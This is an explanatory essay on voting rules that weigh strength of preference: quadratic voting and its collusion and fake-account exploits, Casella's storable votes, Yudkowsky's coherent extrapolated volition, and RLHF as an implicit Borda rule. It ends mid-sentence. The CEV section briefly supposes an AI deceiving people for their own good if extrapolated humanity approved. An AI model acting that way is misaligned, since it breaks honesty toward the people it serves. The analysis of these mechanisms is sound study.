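The result is less secure if one side thinks its votes are more likely to matter. In *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, Goodman and Porter (2020) imagine that taxpayers put their chance of casting the decisive vote at two in a million, while people who would benefit from a spending project put theirs at one in a million. The taxpayers buy twice as many votes for each dollar at stake, so they can defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its cost.

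Weyl had studied a milder version of this problem. People who support the likely loser tend to expect a closer vote, because their own opinion is slight evidence that their side is stronger than it looks. They therefore buy more votes. In his examples, the resulting loss never exceeded 5% on the inefficiency measure, and majority rule usually did worse. In one modelled on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, the loss was 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under majority rule.

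The disagreement is mainly about where people's mistakes come from. Weyl assumes that when people misjudge their chance of changing the outcome, their errors have nothing to do with which side they are on. He accepts that quadratic voting would probably stay inefficient if the errors did depend on people's side, but he considers that unrealistic. Goodman and Porter think organised groups would cause such errors by telling their members that every vote counts. Campaigns already do this, which makes Weyl's assumption hard to defend.

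Goodman and Porter also argue that the effort of voting favours people with a lot at stake. In their example, one person would gain $100 from a proposal and 200 others would each lose $1.01, and everyone thinks an extra vote has a 1 in 25 chance of changing the result. If voting is free, the opponents win by about 4 votes to 2. If voting takes a dollar's worth of time, each opponent has only a few cents to gain from it, so they don't vote and the proposal passes. Goodman and Porter claim that majority rule would have stopped the proposal, but the opponents would have just as little reason to vote under that system.

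They conclude more broadly that quadratic voting helps where strong interests have too little influence, as they think is true of gay rights, and does harm where such interests already have too much, as with government contractors.

### Buying votes together

Members of a group can buy more votes by coordinating than they would separately. Suppose *n* people each have a gap of *S* and agree to treat a gain to any of them as their own. An extra vote is then worth *pnS* to each instead of *pS*, so each buys *n* times as many votes.

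If B's ten supporters each have a gap of 40, B should lose. With the same 2% chance as before, they buy 4 votes in total and A's supporters buy 6. But if three of the ten collude, each buys 1.2 votes instead of 0.4, which raises B's total to 6.4, enough to win. A's sixty supporters could also collude and multiply their total by 60, but Olson's argument about organising large groups suggests they would find it harder.

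Under quadratic voting, colluders have a reason to cheat each other. One who secretly buys 0.4 votes instead of the agreed 1.2 saves $1.28 and gives up only 64 cents of expected benefit. They have no such reason under VCG, because they pay nothing as long as both make large claims.

A single rich supporter can also save money by having other people buy some of the votes. In Goodman and Porter's example, the person with $100 at stake spends $4 on 2 votes. Sharing the $4 equally with three allies would buy 4 votes. Adding a fourth ally would bring the total to almost 4.5, enough to defeat the 200 opponents.

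Fake identities have the same effect and don't require any allies. A person who buys *V* votes from one account pays *V*². If they split the purchase equally over *n* accounts, they pay

*n* × (*V*/*n*)² = *V*²/*n*.

One of B's ten supporters could overturn the result alone by using seven accounts. Buying 0.4 votes through each would cost $1.12 in total, while buying the same 2.8 votes through one account would cost $7.84.

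Weyl estimated how serious these problems would be in an election the size of California's. In his worst case, the colluders are the most extreme people on the losing side.

| Situation | What it would take to do serious harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody suspects collusion, and colluders keep their promises | 3 to 7 colluders |
| Nobody suspects collusion, but colluders may cheat each other | Nearly 100 colluders |
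| Voters expect collusion and buy more votes in response | About 1,000 colluders |
| Nobody suspects fake identities | One person posing as 12 to 24 people |
| Voters expect fake identities | One person posing as hundreds of thousands |

Weyl concludes that schemes large enough to do damage would probably attract the authorities' attention. He used approximations instead of full proofs, and his figures assume that a few people care far more about the outcome than everyone else does. The figures are also reassuring only if voters suspect what is going on, because otherwise seven people could distort a decision made by millions.

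### Credits instead of money

Quadratic voting with money gives rich people an advantage, since a dollar means less to them. The usual remedy is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes and can spread over many decisions.

This changes what the votes measure. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 credits for two decisions. Ann's gaps are 60 and 80, and Bob's are 6 and 8. Ann's best choice is to spend 36 credits on the first decision and 64 on the second, which gives her 6 and 8 votes. Bob's best choice is the same, although he cares only a tenth as much about each decision. Credits therefore normalise people's preferences, with the advantages and drawbacks described earlier. If there is only one decision, everyone who cares at all spends all their credits on it, and the result is the same as under majority rule.

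People can still collude by trading support. If Ann cares only about a park and Bob only about a library, each can buy 10 votes for their own project with 100 credits. If both instead spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that, in general, two such voters can each increase the votes for their project by a factor of √2. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), collusion is the most worrying disadvantage of quadratic voting, with or without a fixed budget.

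### Storable votes

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed, also make people choose between decisions, but without the quadratic rule. Each voter gets a stock of votes and decides how many to use on each issue. Suppose there are seven issues and everyone has seven votes. If B's ten supporters put all their votes on the choice between A and B, while A's sixty supporters use one vote on each issue, B wins by 70 to 60. This is much harder with quadratic credits, because the number of votes grows only with the square root of the credits used, so seven credits give about 2.6 votes. If everyone has one credit per issue and uses them in the same way, B wins only when there are more than 36 issues.

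*Minorities and storable votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2006) tested the idea in laboratory experiments with a permanent minority. The majority could usually outvote the minority, so the minority won only when it cared a lot and the majority cared little. Total payoffs fell slightly or rose compared with majority rule, as the theory predicted.

Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, proposed a simpler version for large elections. Each voter gets one ordinary vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to add to any of them. In their basic model, voters do best by using the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most. If it counts the same as an ordinary vote, it can at most double a person's influence on a proposal. A minority more than half the size of the majority can therefore win, but B's ten supporters can't defeat the sixty.

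The bonus vote improves expected welfare in several of Casella and Gelman's models, though in some only if it isn't given too much weight. If there are four proposals, nobody knows in advance how popular each will be, and strengths of preference are spread evenly from 0 to 1, adding the bonus vote makes majority rule's advantage over a coin toss 12% larger. But if supporters and opponents of every proposal care equally on average, the gain per person becomes tiny in a large electorate. The bonus vote is most useful when one side cares more than the other.

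### Linked decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) took the same idea further. Suppose Ann and Bob face a series of decisions between two options. In each decision, each person is equally likely to prefer either option, and equally likely to have a gap of 1 or 2. When they disagree, the group wants to side with whoever has the larger gap. With only one decision, both would always claim a gap of 2, so the best they can do when they disagree is toss a coin.

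Now suppose they disagree on two decisions. Ann has a gap of 2 on the first and 1 on the second, and Bob has the reverse. Coin tosses would give each of them an expected gain of 1.5. If each must claim a large gap on exactly one decision, Ann names the first and Bob the second, and both gain 2. Ann could pretend to care more about the second, but she would give up her claim on the decision that matters more to her.

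With many decisions, the rule gives each person a quota of claims. Ann must claim a gap of 2 in favour of each option on a quarter of the decisions, and a gap of 1 in favour of each on another quarter. The group then treats all the claims as true. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of decisions grows, the share on which people must lie to meet their quotas shrinks towards zero. The outcomes approach those the group would choose if it knew everyone's preferences, and coalitions gain almost nothing by manipulating the rule. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound on the number of lies, but the main theorem still holds.

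The quotas have to match how often people really have each preference, so whoever designs the rule must know these frequencies in advance. The proof also assumes that preferences are independent from one decision to the next and from one person to another, so it doesn't cover a permanent minority that always has the same opponents.

Like the 100 points discussed earlier, a fixed budget over many issues shows only how strongly a person feels about one issue compared with another. Multiplying all of Ann's gaps by ten would not change her claims.

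### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both voting methods on real political issues. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions that might appear on the state ballot that November. These concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teacher tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance.

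After removing unusable answers, Casella and Sanchez had 306 people who received a bonus vote and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. People in the second group could vote on all four propositions with a weight of 1, on three with a weight of 1.2, on two with a weight of 1.5, or on one with a weight of 2. To encourage participants to vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

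In both groups, all four results were the same as under majority rule. To find out how often they might differ, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections for each group. For each election, they drew an electorate of the same size at random from the original group, allowing repeats. They measured welfare as the total points of everyone on the winning side, scaled so that random decisions score 0% and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%. The figures below are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes.

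| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Of elections with a minority victory, share with lower welfare than under majority rule | 11% | 31% |

Using the votes that participants had actually cast, Casella and Sanchez found that the bonus vote achieved 29% of the improvement still possible over majority rule, and quadratic voting achieved 64%. But when the minority won, welfare fell more often under quadratic voting (36% of elections) than under the bonus vote (28%).

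The two columns are hard to compare because majority rule worked almost perfectly in the quadratic voting group. Casella and Sanchez therefore combined the groups and simulated how everyone would vote under each method. Minorities then won at least once in 34% of elections under quadratic voting and 18% under the bonus vote, and the share of these elections with lower welfare was about the same (13% and 14%). Average welfare was 97% under quadratic voting, 94% under the bonus vote and 89% under majority rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

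Participants didn't always vote as the theory recommends. About three quarters used their bonus vote on the proposition to which they had given the most points. In the quadratic voting group, 40% put everything on one proposition, although only 24% should have done so given their points. Mistakes tend to cancel out only when they are random and both sides make them. In the bonus vote group, supporters of the immigration proposition gave it more points in total than its opponents did, but the opponents used more bonus votes on it. The bonus votes therefore increased the opponents' lead, even though the opponents cared less in total. Only a few people accounted for this result, so it may have been chance.

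Adding to quadratic voting a compulsory ordinary vote on each proposition reduced minority victories from 30% to 19% of elections. It also reduced the share of those victories that lowered welfare from 31% to 18%, but average welfare barely changed.

The test shows that these methods can help minorities without reducing average welfare, at least when people vote on their own. The points have the same limit as any fixed budget. The survey also gave people little reason to collude or register twice, the main dangers when real money is at stake.

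### Fake accounts and organised groups in practice

The best evidence on these dangers comes from quadratic funding, a related method for dividing money among projects that benefit many people. People donate to projects, and a central fund tops up the donations. If the donations to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project should receive

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

Under quadratic funding, a single donation of $100 produces $100, but 100 donations of $1 produce $10,000. This rewards projects that many people value, but it equally rewards one person who donates $1 from each of 100 accounts. People can also gain by supporting each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives the example of two people who each have *c* dollars and give half to their own project and half to the other's. Each project receives 2*c*, twice what its owner spent. With ten people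 splitting their money equally among all ten projects, each project would receive ten times what its owner spent. In practice the central fund is limited, which reduces these gains.

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding to distribute real money. In its ninth round of grants, it caught some people using several accounts and others submitting the same project more than once. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that 6.4% of users in the eleventh round were fake and that fraud cost 0.61% of the funding. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) reported that the platform flagged 27.9% of users as suspicious in the next round. For the fourteenth round, Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* put the flagged share at 35.8% of users, who made 26.9% of the contributions. Not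 all flagged users are fake, and these percentages depend partly on how strict the detection software was. Still, they suggest that fake accounts became a large problem within a few rounds.

Charging a fee for each wallet doesn't stop people from gaining votes by splitting their tokens between wallets. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that vote using tokens on a blockchain, where anyone can open as many wallets as they like. Under the square-root rule they examined, a wallet with *w* tokens has √*w* votes. If each extra wallet costs *c* tokens in fees, an attacker does best to put another *c* tokens in each one, which gives 1/(2√*c*) votes for every token spent. With a fee of 0.01 tokens, 10,000 tokens give 50,000 votes, compared with 100 votes from a single wallet. Raising the fee lowers the number of votes per token, but an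 attacker with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes, so the rule limits only honest people who keep their tokens in one wallet.

Bennett and colleagues used 50 past votes in five organisations to calculate how much voting power an attacker could gain under square-root voting by splitting tokens over many wallets. The attacker's power increased by a factor of between 1,172 and 4,039. In one organisation, Uniswap, an attacker could have won a vote for about $75,000, compared with $300 million under its existing rule of one vote per token. Nobody carried out these attacks. Voters also keep their tokens under this kind of square-root voting, so they don't pay for a strong claim as they would if they bought votes.

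Checking identities would stop fake accounts but not cooperation between real people. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) show that quadratic funding gives too much money to a project if donors care about each other as well as themselves. Suppose one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one person, whose many friends donate to it out of kindness. As the number of friends grows, the second project receives nearly the whole fund, even though nobody has lied or made a secret agreement. This resembles the problem Dworkin saw in external preferences, since the one person's benefit is counted again through each friend's donation.

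Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who helped run Gitcoin's funding rounds, and six of them complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. One said that a project with many friends could "slightly farm the mechanism". Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that gives less weight to donations from people who are connected to each other. In the year and a half after its introduction, 89% of Gitcoin's rounds used it, and it distributed just over $4 million. The interviewees generally preferred it, and it produced higher welfare in simulations. But it requires information about people's connections, so those who can hide theirs may still be able to exploit it.

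## An AI that infers wishes instead of asking: coherent extrapolated volition

The rules described so far rely on what people say or buy. If an AI could work out people's wishes without asking, nobody could mislead it by exaggerating. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI far more intelligent than humans should go further and act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

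### From a decision to a volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for the red box because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in the blue box. Fred has decided on the red box, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is to have the blue one, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Under CEV, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The wish to be a better person matters when, for example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. The AI detects that his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself considers no reason to kill. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Fred's extrapolated volition doesn't include killing Steve.

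Three quantities describe how far the AI can rely on an extrapolated wish:

- Spread is unpredictability. The AI might find only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is inconsistency. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the blue box at once. Other wishes might make sense to him only after long education, or not at all.

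### Why the 60/10 remark is about blocking

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes. It increases when more people agree, and when they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases when more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. Because coherence depends on strength as well as numbers, it differs from a majority vote, and this is why Yudkowsky says, as mentioned earlier, that 10% of humanity might counter 60%.

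But opponents of a wish can cancel coherence more easily than its supporters can create it. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about, and as spread, muddle and distance increase, a request to act loses force faster than a warning does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

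So the remark about 60% and 10% describes a minority stopping something. The AI would need more agreement to go further and do what the minority wants.

The example of 100 people shows how much weaker this is. A's sixty supporters have a total of 600 points, and B's ten supporters have 700. Yudkowsky gives no figure for how much support a change needs, but suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes a change only if support is at least twice the opposition.

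| Policy in force now | Result under the sum rule | Result if support must be twice the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | B | Neither |
| A | B | A |
| B | B | B |

The ten can always stop the AI from introducing A, but they get B only if it is already in force. If A is in force, the requirement protects the sixty instead, although they care less in total.

More generally, suppose support must be at least *t* times the opposition. A minority of *k* people with a gap of *S* can block a majority of *m* people with a gap of *w* when

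*tkS* > *mw*,

and can get its own way when

*kS* ≥ *tmw*.

If *t* is 2, five people with a gap of 70 can stop A, but it takes 18 to bring about B. Under the sum rule, nine are enough to do either.

The distinction disappears when only two outcomes are possible, because preventing one brings about the other. If A is in force, the ten could describe their wish as ending A, which sounds like prevention, or as introducing B. Yudkowsky was thinking of a vast range of possible futures, where ruling one out leaves most of the others open.

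### What the proposal leaves undefined

Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and expected to replace them. He gave no unit for strength and no threshold for action. Emotion and settled philosophy both add to strength, but he didn't explain how to weigh them against each other or how to compare one person's emotions with another's.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) objects to the 60/10 remark on these grounds and adds that some people hold "sacred" values that they refuse to trade for anything. One person may believe that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI might find infinitely strong wishes on both sides. It could cap the strength of every wish, but that would misrepresent people who hold such values.

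The discount for muddle matters as much as the unit. Suppose the wishes of all sixty are muddled, so the AI counts them at half strength. Their opposition to B falls from 600 points to 300. B's 700 points are now more than twice that, so the AI introduces B. The ten blocked A before and now get B, although nobody's feelings have changed.

Somebody must also decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky included all living humans and strongly disliked the idea of giving more weight to wiser and kinder people. Moret objects in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that animals and possible digital minds would then count only as far as humans cared about them.

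### Disagreement in the later account

Yudkowsky returned to CEV in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the reference website Arbital. The page advises against making CEV the goal of a first advanced AI, because CEV would be too hard to get right. It also discusses disagreement in more detail.

Where wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave people alone. If nearly everyone wants protection from a murderous AI but people disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect them and let them choose their own toppings. Sometimes people have to share, as when two people want juice and no kind suits both. Arbital suggests finding a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and tossing a coin or something similar to decide which of them gets the kind they like. The example doesn't settle whether groups of sixty and ten should have equal chances.

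Arbital repeats that a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one, and compares this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". Bostrom designed it for someone who is unsure which of several ethical theories is right. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence, much of which can be concentrated on the decisions that matter most under that theory. As with voting credits, using more influence on one decision leaves less for others, but this shows only how much someone cares about one decision compared with others.

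In Arbital's example, a small group of vegans should be able to prevent cruelty to animals because most people would gain little from the cruelty. This is another case of blocking, and it depends on the majority having little at stake. Moret gives reasons to doubt that. Humans already cause farm animals enormous suffering for the sake of taste, and might one day spread wild animals to other planets because they enjoy nature. People may resist giving up these pleasures even if they don't want animals to suffer.

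Arbital also defends giving every living person equal weight, partly because it is an obvious rule for people to settle on. In a comment on the page, a reader objects that others could just as well propose weights based on current influence, or include everyone who has ever lived. The reader adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, so the rule seems poorly suited to avoiding conflict with them.

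### Does reading wishes remove the exploit?

Exaggeration doesn't work on an AI that reads wishes correctly, but cultivating stronger feelings does. Suppose B has only five supporters, each with a true gap of 40, and support must again be twice the opposition. They can't stop A, but they could if they worked themselves up to a gap of more than 60. To bring about B, each would need a gap of 240, which is far beyond the end of the scale. Cultivating stronger feelings therefore helps mostly with blocking. It works because the definition of coherence gives weight to strong emotions.

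Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, raises the broader objection that anyone who can change other people's values, for example through propaganda or forced assimilation, can change what the AI infers.

A group can also gain weight by growing. Ten people with a gap of 40 can't bring about B, but thirty can. Baum points out that governments have used fertility policy to maintain majorities, and that if the AI counted artificial minds, someone could mass-produce them. A group can also remove its rivals. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds an AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and another country kills that country's population so that the AI will follow the survivors' values. Counting only people who were alive on some earlier date would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose the date.

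Certainty may be an advantage too, because a settled philosophy adds to coherence, while muddle and spread reduce a wish's influence. A person who never doubts could therefore outweigh someone who cares just as much but sees both sides. This objection also follows from the definitions, although some dogmatists would count as muddled under Yudkowsky's account. Fred's volition is muddled, for example, if he refuses to consider that the red box might be empty but would be indignant to find it empty. Someone whose certainty involves no factual mistake and who would never regret it would not count as muddled.

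Thomas Cederborg noticed a way for a tiny minority to take everything without lying or changing anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added to Arbital's page in 2023. In Bostrom's original parliamentary proposal, the parties bargain in the knowledge that, without a deal, one of them will become dictator at random. Suppose 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, having nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100, then even if every other dictator would create the best future, the random choice is worth

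0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse for ordinary people than getting nothing, so they would do better to let the 1% have all the resources in return for not creating hell. The 1% aren't bluffing, so an AI that read their minds would confirm the threat. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

### Would extrapolation dissolve fanaticism?

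A defender of CEV can reply that these dangers come from people as they are now. Many fanatical wishes depend on false beliefs, or on hatred the person doesn't approve of, and extrapolation is meant to remove both. Yudkowsky also expected kindness to add up across people while hatreds cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well.

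Hatreds cancel out only if they are about equally strong, which they aren't when a large population is hostile to a small group. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who mildly favoured persecuting 100 others, support was twice the opposition. The persecution would still go ahead if support had to be at least twice the opposition, but not if it had to be three times. Unless extrapolation removes the hostility itself, the victims' safety depends on the required ratio, which Yudkowsky left open.

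*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that people's moralities rest on a shared human core. It criticises a story in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal about religious extremists and an atheist who each consider how to program a powerful AI. In the paper's account, the two sides accept each other's arguments and discover that they share a single volition. In Yudkowsky's version, they agree only to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and the extremists agree because they expect everyone to end up sharing their faith. The story shows how enemies might accept the same procedure, but it is not evidence that they would agree on the result.

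Reflection can also make people's views more extreme. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through careful reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. He probably didn't wish for this before he studied the question. Such reflection also makes a view more settled, which would give it more weight under CEV. Growing up together doesn't guarantee milder wishes either, since groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members.

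### Could people choose the procedure themselves?

CEV also covers people's wishes about how CEV itself should work. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a person's volition includes only the desires they would want it to include, so an enthusiasm that someone had cultivated in order to win might not count. Humanity could also replace the procedure with one it preferred.

This would help with people who, on reflection, regretted letting a campaign stir them up, but not with people who were proud of their commitment. The AI also needs some rule for combining wishes before it can find out which rule humanity would choose. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere first required a vote by men. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers must choose the starting point. He thought different reasonable starting points might lead to essentially the same result, but allowed that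 they might not.

The starting rule could leave a minority in danger. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would remain selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a possible safeguard, he suggested letting one person look at the predicted outcome and decide whether the AI should go ahead.

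Arbital describes a further safeguard, in which the AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the plan based on everyone's wishes. If the plan was rejected, the AI would make a new one, leaving out any parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if they had the power to. If that plan was rejected too, the AI would shut down. This protects a minority that helped to build the AI, but gives no veto to people who didn't, however much they have at stake.

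### Doing nothing when wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, rather than force an answer. This gives minorities some protection, since an AI that does nothing doesn't act against them.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) expected that extrapolated wishes would probably fail to converge. The AI would then have no real effect, and nothing would stop others from building a powerful AI by different methods. More recently, *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing converges on a coherent endpoint, and plans for many people and organisations pursuing different goals.

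Inaction also favours existing arrangements. If A is already in force, B's ten supporters must accept it, even though B would win under the sum rule. But broad blocking power doesn't entrench everything. In the earlier park example, support is about 45 times the opposition, so the AI would build the park unless its threshold was extremely high. Entrenchment is a greater danger when the two sides are closer, or when the AI treats sacred values as infinitely strong, because a single opponent who held one could then block the park forever.

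Yudkowsky raised much the same problem two days after he first wrote the proposal. If changing the AI's initial procedure required very broad agreement, humanity might never be able to correct the programmers' mistakes. So he decided that his rules about coherence and influence might suit a world people live in, but should not obstruct changes to the procedure itself. A strong enough win might have to be enough to rewrite it completely.

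This reduces the inertia but weakens the protection for minorities. If an 80% majority counts as a strong enough win, it could rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%, who could then no longer block anything. A higher threshold would make this less likely, but it would also make it harder to correct a procedure that treated the 20% badly from the start.

*Position* (2026) suggests that some requirements, including accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, should hold whatever anyone wishes. If extrapolated humanity approved of deceiving people for their own good, an AI following CEV would deceive them, but an AI bound by these requirements would not. Like a bill of rights, they protect a minority only in the matters they cover, and the designers have to choose them without first asking what humanity would want.

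## What language-model training does with strength of preference

Nobody has built an AI that works out what people would want after long reflection. Developers of language models instead rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. People often disagree about which answer is better, and RLHF combines their preferences in a way that amounts to a voting rule.

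### From choices to a trained model

RLHF has three steps:

1. People called labelers read a prompt and two answers, and choose the answer they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score, to predict the labelers' choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

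The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If answers *y* and *z* have scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the predicted chance that a labeler chooses *y* is

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. If labelers choose A over B 60% of the time, A's score exceeds B's by the same amount whether 60% of them firmly prefer A or all of them lean only slightly toward it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

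The third step can turn a small lead into near certainty. In the idealised case Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times *e* to the power of *s* × score, where a weaker penalty means a larger *s*. Suppose labelers choose A over B 52.6% of the time, and the original model gave both equally often. The trained model gives A 52.6% of the time if *s* is 1, 74% if *s* is 10, and 99.5% if *s* is 50.

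### Which voting rule it is

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that RLHF ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of choices between *y* and *z* that *y* wins. If the reward model predicts too few wins for *y* on average, raising *r*(*y*) improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering *r*(*y*) does. At the best fit, the average prediction is therefore exactly right:

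average of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over *z* = average of *P*(*y*, *z*) over *z* = Borda score of *y*.

Let *f*(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all alternatives *z*. This function is the same for every answer, and it rises with *t*. The Borda score of *y* equals *f*(*r*(*y*)), so the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda score does.

Before fitting the reward model, many developers replace the labelers' choices on each pair with the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule.

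The two rules can disagree. In Moulin's earlier example, fifteen voters rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and eleven rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If these are labelers ranking answers, and they always choose the answer they prefer, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against *a* | Wins against *b* | Wins against *c* | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 15 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 58% | 2 |
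| *b* | 11 of 26 | – | 26 of 26 | 71% | 1 |
| *c* | 11 of 26 | 0 of 26 | – | 21% | 0 |

Replacing the raw choices with majority labels, which looks like routine data cleaning, changes the option that RLHF favours from *b* to *a*.

As described earlier, adding similar options can change who wins a Borda count. In this example, *c* might be a clumsier paraphrase of *b*, and without *c*, *a* would win. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide when two answers count as close.

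Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable compared with most alternatives. An answer that some people love and others hate tends to score poorly, so critics say the rule favours bland answers. Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they must score every answer with one limited formula. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every labeler prefers the other.

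### How noise reveals some strength

A single choice between two answers doesn't record how much the labeler cares, but the share of choices each answer gets can contain some information about strength of preference. People who care little may choose almost at random, while people who care a lot rarely choose the answer they like less.

Gölz and colleagues model this by giving each person their own utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who prefers A to B by a given gap chooses A with probability σ(*β* × gap). The number *β* measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. In the example of 100 people, sixty prefer A by 0.1 on this scale, ten prefer B by 0.7, and thirty choose at random. If everyone makes one choice, the expected results are:

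| *β* | Chance that one of the sixty chooses A | Chance that one of the ten chooses B | Choices for A | Choices for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 66.8% | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 97.1% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 20 | 88.1% | almost 100% | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 75 | 25 |

B wins narrowly when *β* is 1, as it does under the sum rule, but A wins when *β* is 5, because of the shape of σ. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line, so a person with seven times the gap leans almost seven times as far from 50%. Further out it flattens, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. When *β* is 1, each of the ten has 6.7 times the influence of each of the sixty, which is enough to outweigh a group six times as large. When *β* is 5, each of the ten has only 3.8 times the influence. The winner changes when *β* is about 2.1.

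B wins only if labelers are very unreliable. When *β* is 1, labelers choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 27% of the time. Gölz and colleagues suggest that 1% is a reasonable assumption, which makes *β* about 4.6. At that value, strength of preference still affects the result somewhat, but A wins.

This also assumes that inconsistency means indifference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), labelers sometimes have only a weak preference that depends on the context, or answer without having any preference at all. But a labeler who cares a lot and finds two long answers hard to compare will also look indifferent. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point to the opposite error. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous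 advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same size because it measures how easy a choice is, not how much it matters.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

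They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

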